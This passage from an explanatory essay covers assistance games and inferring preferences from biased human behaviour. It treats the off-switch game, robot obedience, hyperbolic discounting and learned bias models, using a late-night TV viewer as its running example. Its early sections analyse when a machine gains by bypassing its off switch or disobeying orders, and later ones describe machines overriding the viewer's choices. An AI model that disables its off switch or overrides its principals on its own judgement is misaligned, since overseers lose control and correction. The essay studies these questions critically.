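
which is Boltzmann rationality for two options. (The paper writes β for the inverse of this constant, so there a large β means a worse chooser.) At β = 1 the viewer decides correctly 88% of the time and waiting is worth 0.96. At β = 0.1 they are right only 55% of the time and waiting is worth 0.30, which is less than the 0.4 from going ahead, so the machine does better by bypassing the switch. The break-even point is a viewer who is right 60% of the time, exactly as often as the machine's own best guess.

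For a belief that follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the advantage of waiting over the next best option:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ is the slope of π, or how much more likely the person is to allow an action as it gets better. C is the event that the person overrules the machine's best guess. Uncertainty makes waiting more attractive, but only in proportion to how well the person's decisions track U. In the paper's example, a self-driving car takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler a big red button, because the car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler's decisions would barely track U.

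*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a later version of the game and reaches a compatible result. A robot facing a fully rational person never disables the switch. With a boundedly rational person, it leaves the switch enabled only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. But designers can't just add uncertainty until the robot always defers, because in the original paper's simulations, a robot with more uncertainty than its evidence warranted produced less value for the person. The loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from.

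Systematic error affects the calculation differently from noise. Suppose the viewer lets every episode run at midnight, and U measures what they would endorse. The slope is then zero, and waiting is worth 0.4, the same as not asking. A machine that wrongly models the viewer as rational will calculate that waiting is worth 1.2 a night, so it will wait and deliver 0.4. The off switch works and the viewer keeps control, but they decide at midnight, when they allow even episodes they would not endorse. If the worst nights also have the best cliffhangers, the viewer may be more likely to allow an episode when U is lower. The average slope is then negative, and the formula gives a machine that accounts for this a reason *never* to wait.

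### Orders that the machine may refuse

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extends the question to a series of orders. In each round, a person who knows θ gives a robot an order, and the robot either obeys or does something else. The paper compares a blindly obedient robot with one that infers θ from all the orders so far and takes the best action under its estimate. It proves that the optimal robot is blindly obedient if and only if the person is rational. If the person is noisily rational, the optimal robot does at least as well in expectation as one that obeys, and in the long run it follows only the orders that are right. When the person makes more errors, the robot can gain more over obedience, but it also learns θ more slowly.

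These guarantees hold when the robot has the right model of the person. Milli and colleagues also examined what happens when the model is wrong. A robot that uses the maximum likelihood estimate, the θ that makes the orders most probable, acts the same even if it has the wrong β, because β only rescales θ. The optimal robot is less robust, since β also determines how much weight it gives the orders relative to its prior. Missing features do more harm. In simulations, a robot whose model left out something the person cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed, whereas a robot with irrelevant extra features erred towards obeying. They suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order while checking whether its model can account for them, and that it keep obeying if the model can't.

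Their analysis applies to the viewer if we treat the 30 nightly decisions as orders to play or to stop, with the same two options each night. A Boltzmann model again infers from them that playing is better, and a robot that acts on this estimate will disobey the orders to stop. If the viewer endorses sleep, the robot overrules them on just the nights when they chose what they endorse. The trial period wouldn't catch this, because some θ easily explains each order on its own. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people are not truly noisily rational and call for work on other human models, citing Evans and colleagues as a step in that direction. They recommend that robots err on the side of obedience until such models are reliable.

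### Russell's reply

Stuart Russell, a co-author of all three Berkeley papers above, takes up human error in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He replies that a machine should infer people's preferences by modelling the cognition that produces their behaviour, rather than reading preferences directly from the behaviour. His example is Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016. Some of Lee's moves led to defeat, but it would be silly to infer that he wanted to lose. He wanted to win but, like any human player, could not calculate far enough ahead.

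The reply is right that the framework allows any policy as π_H, including one with limited foresight, habits or a weakness for cliffhangers. But the Go example is unusually easy, because everyone knows in advance what counts as winning. Nobody has that knowledge of what the viewer wants, so anyone modelling the viewer's cognition has to decide which parts of the viewer's psychology are preferences and which are limitations. The reply therefore describes a research programme, and whether an actual assistance game benefits from it depends on the human model its designers choose.

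### The human models in a working assistant

For years researchers solved assistance games only in tiny worlds with about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a much larger game, set in the video game Minecraft, in which a person builds a house and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells with ten block types, which allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The parameter θ is the house plan. Placing or removing a block correctly earns one point, and doing so incorrectly loses one.

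PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, failed to produce a useful assistant. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts the house plan and the person's next action from what has happened so far, and a search procedure uses those predictions to plan the assistant's actions. With a simulated person, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best PPO variant, and reduced the number of times the person placed or broke a block from 200 to 158.

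Training requires a π_H, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Two assume people choose roughly optimally, and one of these approximates Boltzmann rationality. Three imitate recordings of five people building houses over 18 sessions. The other three use piKL, which searches for rewarding actions but starts from the imitated behaviour. The table gives four of the eight, with the real builders for comparison.

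| Human model | Error in predicting people building alone | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (approximately Boltzmann) | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero (near-optimal search) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation, all recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL, all recordings | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The models based on reward alone predicted people badly and built far too fast. Imitation predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it fell behind real builders. Laidlaw and colleagues chose piKL for the final assistant. Its formula resembles the limited-computation formula with starting inclinations p₀, but here the inclinations come from recordings of real people.

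In a later test with real people, each participant built the same house once for practice and then four times in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. Participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, against 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert, and they needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When someone removed one block from a wall AssistanceZero had built too high, it often removed the other extra blocks.

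This is good evidence that a realistic human model makes a better assistant, and it supports part of Russell's reply. It doesn't show that the assistant can find out what people would endorse. The experimenters gave each participant a plan, displayed as a transparent blueprint in the game, so they knew θ while they recorded the behaviour and could separate the builders' habits and slips from their goal. There is no blueprint for the viewer, so even if an assistant imitated the viewer's nights accurately, late episodes included, someone would still have to say whether those episodes came from the habit or the goal.

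Laidlaw and colleagues sketch a way to train chatbots by the same method. One language model would play a person with a written task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The target would again be written down beforehand, this time as the task description.

### Two papers from 2026

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) uses no choice model. In each of T rounds, the person knows their current preference, which may change between rounds, and acts. The assistant sees the action, responds, and then sees the reward that both receive. It can therefore run a separate trial-and-error learner for each action the person might take, gradually learning which response earns the most reward. The person also follows a prescribed algorithm, which uses their past preferences to compute a good joint plan and their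 part in it.

The paper proves that the pair's total reward is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows only as T^(3/4). No efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

An assistant that observes the reward can learn from it rather than from the viewer's choices. If the reward measured what the viewer endorses, the assistant could learn to switch off the television even if the viewer always pressed play. In a real product, the reward has to come from some source, such as the viewer's ratings. A rating given at midnight would make the midnight preference part of the target, just as the choices did, while a rating given the next morning might not. The theorem applies to either rating, and the part about the human assumes someone who knows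 their preferences and follows the algorithm without error.

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) keep Boltzmann rationality but nest it. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks. Two blocks are in place, and each player will add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants A, but the robot puts the chance of that at only 20%.

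The person puts a block at the side. A robot that assumes a near-perfect Boltzmann builder working alone reasons that someone who wants A would certainly do this and someone who wants B would do it half the time. Its probability for A rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third, so it puts its own block on top and completes B. If the person had put a block on top, the robot would have been certain of B. The person can't get shape A with either move, and assuming a more rational person doesn't help. The same failure occurs whenever the robot's initial probability for A is below one third.

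Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this with a new robot that expects the person to anticipate the first robot's reaction. Someone who wants B does slightly better by building on top, since that removes all doubt about the goal. The new robot therefore treats a block at the side as a sign that the person wants A, and completes A. For a class of games in which the person can send such signals without losing any reward, they prove that one round of this reasoning produces an optimal pair of policies. The result holds in the limit where β goes to infinity, and the evidence is a computed example without human participants. With a finite β the signal can be very faint, because it depends on the person noticing a small difference in how the first robot would respond.

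Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that the robot is worth having even if the model is inaccurate, because it responds more strongly to what people do and so gives them more control over the outcome. This clearly helps builders who have a shape in mind. A more responsive machine would also give the viewer more control, but it would respond to what the viewer chose at the time, which at midnight is usually to watch another episode.

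## Adding a known bias to the model

Boltzmann rationality treats mistakes as random, but a designer who thinks they know what mistake a person keeps making can write it into the choice model and account for it when inferring the reward. Evans and colleagues did this for two kinds of systematic error, holding false beliefs and abandoning earlier plans. They kept the exponential formula but applied it to the value an option *seems* to have to the biased person at the time. The reward is a separate quantity, so a designer using the model can infer that someone wants a thing they usually fail to choose.

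### A discount that reverses preferences

The discount factor γ in standard IRL shrinks a reward by the same proportion for every step of delay. Two rewards a day apart therefore keep the same ranking however far off they are. Under *hyperbolic discounting*, a reward that is d steps away counts for

1 / (1 + kd)

of its full value, where k sets the strength of the discount. This curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, so a day's delay matters a great deal today and very little next month.

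In the slides for a talk on the paper, Evans and colleagues give the example of a choice between $70 in seven days and $80 in eight. With k = 1, the $70 seems worth 70/8, or 8.75, and the $80 seems worth 80/9, or 8.89, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. On the seventh day, the $70 seems worth the full 70 and the $80 only 40, so they take the $70. An exponential discounter would make the same choice both times, waiting if γ is above 7/8 and taking the $70 if it is below.

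For behaviour over many steps, the value that a person sees in an action at delay d is

EU_d(s, a) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[EU_{d+1}(s′, a′)]

where U is the reward and a′ is what the person expects to do in the next state. They act with probability proportional to exp(β EU₀). The discount alone doesn't determine a′, so the modeller has to decide how well people foresee their own behaviour. A *naive* planner expects to go on weighing rewards in the future as they do now. A *sophisticated* planner knows that once the next step arrives it will be the present, with d back at zero and the same pull towards whatever is close.

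### Two routes past a donut store

Evans and colleagues illustrate the two planners on a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café and two identical donut stores. Alice sets out for the café by the shortest route, which passes the farther of the two stores, but when she reaches the store she goes in and eats a donut. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the store and eats at the café.

The same tastes can lead to both paths. Suppose, for example, that a donut is worth 4 to each of them, a meal at the café is worth 8, and k = 1.

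| Destination | Steps from the start | Value seen from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer donut store | 6 | 4/7 = 0.57 |
| Farther donut store | 7 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| Café, short route | 10 | 8/11 = 0.73 |
| Café, long route | 12 | 8/13 = 0.62 |

Alice is naive, so she sets off on the short route to the café. One step from the donut store, the donut seems worth 4/2, or 2, while the café is still four steps away and seems worth 8/5, or 1.6, so she goes into the donut store. Beth is sophisticated and knows that the short route would end with a donut, which is worth 0.50 to her now. She compares that with 0.57 for the nearer donut store and 0.62 for the café by the long route, and takes the long route. If roadworks closed the long route, she would walk straight to the nearer donut store, even though a meal at the café is worth twice as much to her as a donut.

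People who foresee their own bias can still choose badly. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) analyses this with a simpler discount, which multiplies whatever happens now by a constant b and leaves the future unchanged. Suppose b is 2, and writing a report takes 1 unit of effort on Thursday or 1.5 on Friday. On Thursday, writing it immediately feels like 2 units, so both naive planners, who don't foresee their bias, and sophisticated planners, who do, wait until Friday. Now suppose they can also write it on Saturday, for 2.25 units. The naive planner still waits until Friday, when writing it immediately feels like 3 units, and so puts it off again until Saturday. The sophisticated planner foresees this second delay and writes the report on Thursday, because 2 is less than 2.25.

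Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a sophisticated planner's total cost is never more than b times the minimum, whereas a naive planner's can grow exponentially with the size of the task. When the task is to collect rewards, the naive planner always gets at least 1/b of the best possible total, but the sophisticated planner may get an exponentially small share of it. So even when a person knows their own weaknesses, an observer can't read what they want directly from their choices.

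### Inferring tastes, beliefs and bias together

An observer who sees only the paths doesn't know whether Alice is naive, how strongly she discounts or what she believes about the shops. Evans and colleagues infer all of these at once. Their model describes a person by a reward function U, a belief p about the state of the world, a discount strength k, a type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated) and a rationality parameter β. Bayes' rule then gives

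P(U, p, k, type, β | actions) ∝ P(actions | U, p, k, type, β) × P(U, p, k, type, β)

The last term is the prior, which is uniform over a bounded range for each quantity. A program tries every combination on a grid of values and scores each one by how probable it makes the observed path.

Someone who plans well would be unlikely to take Alice's path. They would go to the nearer store if they wanted a donut, and walk on if they wanted the café. Under the model, either Alice acts very randomly or she is a naive planner. If she is naive, the café must be worth more to her than a donut, because she set off towards it, but not so much more that she could walk past the store. With the numbers above and no random slips, the café must be worth between about 6.3 and 10 to her. An observer who recorded only where she ate would miss this and conclude that she likes donuts.

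Beth's path also has more than one explanation. Suppose a noodle shop on her long route is closed. She may have been avoiding the donuts, or she may have wanted noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the café. The model represents her belief as a probability that the shop is open. She revises this probability by Bayes' rule as she sees more, and the model averages the value of each action over her belief. Her route is good evidence that she likes noodles if she was confident the shop was open, but no evidence about noodles if she knew the shop was closed. The model keeps both possibilities, along with the others on the grid, and weights each by its probability.

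The talk by Evans and colleagues adds a case in which the person never does the task. Someone promises on the first day to comment on a friend's paper, then does nothing for the remaining seven. Commenting would have a one-time utility of −1, after which the friend's benefit would be worth R a day until the paper is due. Inference with a model of an unbiased planner gives a low estimate of R. Allowing for naive discounting gives a higher estimate, though still a low one, because strong discounting can explain part of the inaction.

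For example, suppose R = 0.6 and k = 1. Doing the work on the second day would bring six days of benefit, 3.6 in total, for an effort of 1. On the first day, the work is still a day away and its effort feels like only 0.5, so the promise looks worth making. On the second day, the effort feels like the full 1. Waiting another day would reduce that by 0.5 and lose only 0.3 of the benefit as the person then sees it, so they wait, and they do the same the next day. Someone who cared about helping can therefore leave the same record as someone who didn't care much. The discounting model doesn't prove that this person cared, but it allows for it. An unbiased planner would make a promise and then ignore it only if its choices were very random.

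### Three lunches

Each of these examples uses a single episode. The most relevant result comes from three episodes with the same agent, who eats at a donut store twice and at the vegetarian café once. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts from the number of visits and treats the café visit as noise. Evans and colleagues' model gives a probability of 0.59 (±0.05) that the agent prefers the café.

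The agent reached the café by Beth's long route. A person who likes donuts best has no reason to detour around a donut store, but a person who prefers the café and is prone to temptation could easily take all three paths. The detour is therefore stronger evidence of what the agent prefers than the other two choices combined.

Still, a probability of 0.59 means odds of about three to two, which are weak grounds for action. The figure also depends on the prior, and rises when the modeller gives very noisy behaviour a lower prior probability, because noise is the main rival explanation of the detour. The model also assumes that the agent plans in the same way at every lunch. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) lists the work of Evans and colleagues among several methods that account for human suboptimality, and notes that all of them assume the person's policy stays fixed over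 time. But Alice might learn to take the long way round after eating a few donuts, and so change from a naive planner to a sophisticated one partway through the record.

### Human judges as the standard

To check whether 0.59 is the right answer, Evans and colleagues showed the same paths to people and asked what they inferred. The agent is just a line on a map, so it has no preferences of its own to compare with the answer. The comparison assumes that people are good at working out what others want in simple, familiar situations.

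For the three lunches, 50 people judged whether the agent preferred the café or the donut store, and 54% said the café. The paper calls this a majority and gives a 95% margin of error of 7 points, so the range includes an even split. If each judge gave a single answer, 54% is 27 people out of 50, and the usual margin would be nearer 14 points. The judges clearly didn't just count visits, because most would then have answered "donuts". But random guessing would have produced a similar figure, so the judges' agreement with the model is weak evidence that either is right.

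The other two experiments tested how people explain the agent's behavior. In one, 120 people learned that the agent knew all about the restaurants and saw two earlier episodes that suggested it preferred the café. One group then saw Alice's path and another saw Beth's. Both groups scored four explanations from 1 to 3. The researchers had picked these explanations from the most common answers in a pilot study. People gave the highest scores to giving in to temptation for Alice and avoiding temptation for Beth. They gave lower scores to wanting variety, liking a long walk or preferring donuts. The earlier episodes had largely shown what the agent wanted, so this experiment was more a test of whether people would explain a lapse as temptation than of whether they could discover the preference behind it.

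In the remaining experiment, the judges saw no earlier episodes and had no assurance that the agent knew which shops were open. They wrote their own explanations, 31 people for Alice's path and 40 for Beth's. The researchers sorted the answers into categories that matched quantities in the model. For instance, "He did not know there was a closer location" became a belief that gave the nearer store less than a 15% chance of being open. The model and the judges agreed on the three leading explanations for each path. Both ranked false beliefs and plain preferences above temptation, which in the model requires a narrow range of values, such as 6.3 to 10 for Alice. Temptation is therefore not the obvious explanation when observers know little about a person, even for paths designed to show it.

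These experiments support the claim that people allow for systematic error when they interpret one another's behaviour, but they give much weaker support to the claim that the inferred reward is what the person would endorse. Many judges will have opinions about donuts and vegetarian food, and some may have assumed that anyone would prefer to have eaten the healthier meal. Evans and colleagues name two priorities for further work, which are developing alternatives to human judgement and using more realistic settings.

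### Judging a bias by its predictions

Prediction is one such alternative, because researchers can test it against recorded behaviour without asking for anyone's opinion. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) builds limited foresight into the choice model. The modelled person explicitly adds up reward over a limited number of steps, uses a learned estimate for everything after that, and looks further ahead in some situations than in others.

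The experiments tested the limited-foresight model on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. In episodes held back from training, the model's top prediction matched what people did 64.7% of the time on the road, compared with 54.9% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. On the highway, it matched 71.8% of the time, compared with 62.9% for the standard method. People seem to look only a little way ahead, and building this into the planner made its predictions more accurate.

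Kim and colleagues also report that their method learned a reward consistent with the one the standard method learned. A more realistic account of human error therefore improved the predictions without any clear change in the reward. This may be peculiar to tasks like these, where the experimenters gave everyone a score to pursue and people had little reason to want anything else. Still, it means that predictive accuracy is a poor measure of how much adding a bias changes the learned reward. The reward can also change without the predictions improving, as in the example of the viewer's nights.

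### A temptation term in the viewer's nights

The viewer watched another episode on 20 nights out of 30. Suppose the designer believes that the next episode has a pull at midnight that has nothing to do with how good it is for the viewer. They can add a temptation term t, which makes watching more likely but is not part of the reward:

ln [P(watch) / P(sleep)] = β [Q(watch) − Q(sleep) + t]

The left side is still ln 2, or 0.69, so at β = 1 the inferred gap in favour of watching is 0.69 − t.

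| Temptation t | Inferred gap | Option the model counts as better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | Watching |
| 0.4 | 0.29 | Watching |
| 0.69 | 0 | Neither |
| 1.2 | 0.51 | Sleep |
| 2 | 1.31 | Sleep |

Once t exceeds 0.69, the preference reverses, and a machine that maximises the learned reward turns the television off instead of starting episodes. At t = 1.2, sleep is better by 0.51. Without the temptation, a viewer with that preference would still have watched on about 11 nights out of 30 by chance, so in the model temptation accounts for roughly nine of the twenty episodes and noise for the rest. The habit lowers the viewer's modelled reward by an average of 0.34 a night, which is the machine's expected gain from switching off every time.

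The value of t came from the modeller rather than the data. Every row of the table predicts 20 episodes in 30 nights, so all of them fit the record equally well, and another thousand similar nights would not favour one over another. *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) builds on the general point that a person's preferences and biases together carry more information than their behaviour does. Here the viewer's behaviour fixes only the sum of the gap and t, and the modeller has to decide how to divide it. Alice's path narrowed the possibilities because a donut lover's path would have had a different shape. The viewer only watches or sleeps each night, so there is no similar shape to use as evidence. The viewer's morning decisions could provide more evidence, but using them requires another assumption, about whether night or morning decisions show what the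 viewer wants.

Before t was added, changing β altered only the size of the inferred gap. Now it can also alter the direction, because the preference reverses only if t is greater than 0.69/β. If a designer sets t at 1.2 and then lowers β to 0.5, thinking that the viewer is also rather erratic, the gap becomes 1.39 − 1.2, or 0.19, in favour of watching again. Lowering β has then undone the reversal produced by t, even though both guesses about human error were reasonable.

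### Where a value for t could come from

Hyperbolic discounting offers one way to derive t. At midnight, tomorrow's tiredness *c* is a day away and counts for only c/(1 + k) against tonight's enjoyment *e*, so the choice reflects *e* − *c*/(1 + k), while the undiscounted value is *e* − *c*. The difference is

t = ck / (1 + k)

With k = 1, a temptation of 1.2 corresponds to tiredness of 2.4 and enjoyment of 1.89, so the episode seems worth 0.69 at midnight but is actually worth −0.51. This gives t a meaning that someone could check, although observing the nights isn't enough to determine *c* or *k*. This interpretation also assumes that the undiscounted value is the viewer's real preference, but the formula doesn't establish whether the extra weight on tonight is an error at all.

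It is also uncertain whether discounting is the right bias to add. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, report that economists no longer debate whether exponential discounting is accurate and now ask which of many models best explains the departures from it. The size of the bias may also depend on what people are choosing. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2022), in *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards*, note that several recent studies had failed to find present bias for money, the reward that most experiments use. A designer who took k from an experiment with money and applied it to television would be assuming that people discount the two in the same way, which nobody has established.

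A temptation may take a different form from discounting. *What are biases anyway*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, finds many ways to build a toy agent with preferences and biases, because the word "bias" covers mathematically different kinds of object. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models the viewer with two decision systems instead of a discount. Once the content stops being worthwhile, the impulsive system keeps watching with probability p at each step, and the reflective system loses W for each extra step, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. If p is zero, longer sessions mean the person is getting more out of the platform, but if p is above zero, a long session may mean either that the content was good or that the person couldn't stop. In this model, t would depend on how many episodes the viewer had already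 seen, whereas under discounting it would depend on how tired they would be later.

A designer could try to learn the bias from data instead of specifying it, as Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) considered in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, or could bring in evidence other than choices. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, take the second course for streaming services. They give each film two scores for each user: *enrichment* u, the value the user gets from watching it, and *temptation* v, its immediate appeal. The user picks the option with the highest

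λu + (1 − λ)v

and afterwards rates the film by a similar formula with its own weight in place of λ. Comparing ratings with choices can then separate enrichment from temptation, provided that ratings give more weight to enrichment than choices do. Anwar and colleagues assume this, on the grounds that people usually reflect more when they rate a film than when they pick one. The assumption is plausible, but it does the same job as the designer's choice of t.

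Their work also shows that a machine needs to model temptation even when its target excludes it. One of the three authors once ordered the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* from a DVD rental service and returned it unwatched four months later. Recommending the most enriching film achieves nothing if the user then picks something worse. Their recommender therefore multiplies the value of each film by the chance that the user will choose it, and adds the value of what the user would otherwise do. For a student with an exam the next day, the best recommendation may be a dull film, because the student is less likely to watch it instead of studying.

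In simulations, this recommender gave users more enrichment than recommenders based on clicks or on ratings. Anwar and colleagues also tested it with real ratings from MovieLens, a website where people score films. The data didn't record which films users had been offered, so they simulated those choices, and they assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings. Under that assumption the ratings measure enrichment, so the target in this test was a stated preference.

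## Estimating an unknown bias and the cost of getting it wrong

A designer can correct for temptation or discounting only after deciding that one of them is the problem. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. Most people would say the student underestimated the work, a common error that psychologists call the planning fallacy. A designer who had assumed hyperbolic discounting would look for some short-term reward in working late on the paper, and might conclude that the student enjoys it. A machine with that reward function could delete the draft to let the student enjoy writing it again.

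### Learning the choice model from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the choice model instead of picking one. They represented it with a neural network that takes an environment and a reward function and returns a policy. The network's layers imitate the repeated calculation that finds an optimal policy. When the researchers know the rewards, they can train the network until its policies match the person's. Once the network is trained, they can hold it fixed and adjust the reward until the policies match.

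Inferring a person's bias and rewards together requires further assumptions, because any reward function fits the behaviour under some choice model. Shah and colleagues first assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. That still doesn't distinguish someone who perfectly maximises a reward from someone who perfectly minimises its opposite, so they also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the researchers know the rewards in some tasks. Under the near-optimal assumption, a neural network first learns to imitate a simulated optimal agent, and training then adjusts the network and the rewards together. With known rewards, the network learns from those tasks how the person plans, and the researchers use it to infer the rewards in the others.

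The designer could estimate the viewer's temptation *t* from nights when the rewards are known. Suppose the viewer sometimes has an early flight, and everyone agrees that sleep is better by 1 on those nights. If the viewer still watches on half of them, *t* must also be 1 at β = 1. On ordinary nights, subtracting *t* from 0.69 then makes sleep better by 0.31. But if sleep before a flight is really better by only 0.5, *t* is 0.5 and watching is better by 0.19 on ordinary nights. The estimate also assumes that the temptation is equally strong on both kinds of night. Shah and colleagues admit that this sort of assumption is strong, since people probably have different biases in different tasks. Assuming near-optimality instead would not help a viewer who wants to sleep, because the designer would conclude that someone who watches on two nights out of three probably prefers watching.

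The experiments used simulated people moving around 14 × 14 grids, with rewards or penalties on seven squares. There were six kinds of simulated person: an optimal planner, a naive discounter, a sophisticated discounter, a short-sighted planner, and two planners who were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each also had a noisy version, making twelve. Shah and colleagues scored each method by planning with the reward it inferred and measuring what percentage of the maximum true reward the plan collected. Networks trained to assume an optimal person averaged 67.0%, and those trained to assume a Boltzmann-rational one averaged 79.7%. Learning the choice model from a near-optimal start raised the average to 86.4%, and learning it from known rewards raised it to 89.5%.

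These gains come from comparing one network with another, and planning with a network reduces how much reward is recovered. When the simulated person was optimal, an exact calculation recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the learned models recovered between 86% and 89%. The exact calculation also beat the learned models on all five biased planners without noise, even though it wrongly treated them as optimal, because a person who eventually reaches the best square shows where it is, even if they take an odd route. With a Boltzmann-rational person, though, the exact calculation recovered only 8.7%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning the bias was much smaller than the loss from using a network to plan.

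They also tested how well each method predicted the person's moves after the walls had changed. The results for the optimal person are striking.

| Method | Share of possible reward | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model, no near-optimal start | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Learned model, near-optimal start | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learned model, some rewards known | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Exact calculation | 98.1% | 25.7% |

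Several moves are often equally good, which lowers every predictor's accuracy. Even so, the most accurate predictor recovered almost none of the reward, and the least accurate recovered nearly all of it.

The model that predicts behaviour more accurately can have the wrong goal. Suppose a student revises every evening for 99 days and sits an exam on the hundredth. A model in which the student loves revising correctly predicts 99 of the 100 days. A model in which the student wants to pass the exam has the right goal, but if it is slightly wrong about how the student plans, it may get two or three days wrong. A researcher who chose by accuracy would pick the first model, and a machine built on it would offer the student more revision after the exam.

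### Estimating what drivers ignore

A more recent method starts with a known reward and estimates only the bias. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model drivers who can't attend to everything on the road. A driver selects a set of objects C and then plans as if nothing else were there. The probability of selecting a set is

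P(C) ∝ exp(V(C) − |C| + Σ λᵢ nᵢ(C))

V(C) is the reward that the resulting plan would really earn, and |C| is the number of objects in the set, which stands for the mental effort of tracking them. The last term, the bias, multiplies the number of objects of each type, nᵢ, by a weight λᵢ. For example, someone who learned to drive in southern California might have a negative weight for ice.

Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with random weights for ice, traffic cones and parked cars, and recorded 125 short drives by each on a small grid. The method recovered the weights for ice and cones well but did worse on parked cars. Hitting a parked car loses the driver 100 points, so most drivers attend to parked cars whatever their bias, which makes the bias hard to infer from their behaviour. The researchers then used ten real traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, in which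 the surrounding traffic followed recorded human paths, and tested three biases about how other vehicles were moving. They reliably recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers from 80 drives each, or about 12 minutes of driving.

In one test of IRL, they generated 100 drives by someone with a moderate tendency to ignore ice, then gave an IRL method the true reward and let it add a bonus for driving on ice. The best-fitting model was noisier than the original driver, sometimes failed to reach the goal, and largely avoided one of two ice patches that the original driver had visited about equally often. A taste for ice therefore couldn't fully account for a failure to notice it, and a designer could have seen from the poor fit that the choice model was wrong. A designer couldn't detect the mistake this way in the viewer's case, because a taste for television fits the viewer's nights exactly.

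### A bias that reveals the reward

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, asked how much a bias damages inference when the observer knows about it, and how much when the observer doesn't. They began with the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state for someone who plans perfectly:

V(s) = max_a Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum is the value of an action, as in standard IRL, except that the reward can also depend on the action and the state it leads to. Changing one part of the equation at a time gives eight biases.

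| Part of the equation | Biases that result from changing it |
|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Boltzmann noise |
| Transition probabilities P | Illusion of control; optimism or pessimism |
| Reward r | Prospect bias, which compresses large gains and losses and can give losses extra weight |
| Sum of present and future reward | Extremal bias, which values the best moment instead of the total |
| Discount γ | Heavier discounting; a short planning horizon; hyperbolic discounting |

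Each bias has a parameter that sets its strength. Chan and colleagues generated 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. The rewards in three of the states were unknown, and each could take one of four values, giving 64 candidate reward functions. A simulated person with one of these reward functions acted for 3, 15 or 30 steps. The observer then applied Bayes' rule exactly, so any errors came from the behaviour or the choice model, not from approximation.

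The score was the *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the observer ends up giving to the true reward. An observer certain of the true reward would score zero. One who learned nothing and gave all 64 candidates equal probability would score ln 64, or about 4.16.

Chan and colleagues found that seven of the eight biases, all except prospect bias, were at some strength more informative than perfectly rational behaviour when the observer modelled them correctly. They had expected perfectly rational behaviour to be the most informative. With 30 steps, one level of optimism gave the best result, followed by an illusion-of-control setting and mild Boltzmann noise. Many other settings, especially the extreme ones, made inference worse.

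Their driving example shows how a bias can help an observer infer what someone wants. A simulated driver wants to move into the right-hand lane, which has two slower cars in it, without losing speed. She values speed at one of four levels. If she plans seven steps ahead, she merges between the two cars at every level, so watching her reveals almost nothing about how much she values speed. If she plans only three or five steps ahead, she still merges when speed matters little to her. When it matters a lot, she pulls out to overtake the front car and ends up off the road, so the observer can tell from her mistake that she values speed highly.

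| Steps planned ahead | Log loss over four rewards | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.562 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.004 |

A gain of 0.69 is about what an observer would learn from the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The same effect explains why noise in a person's choices can help the observer. A viewer who always takes the better option would watch on all 30 nights whether they preferred watching slightly or strongly. If a Boltzmann-rational viewer watches on 20 nights out of 30, an observer who knows β can infer how strong the preference is as well as which option the viewer prefers.

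### Treating a biased person as noisy

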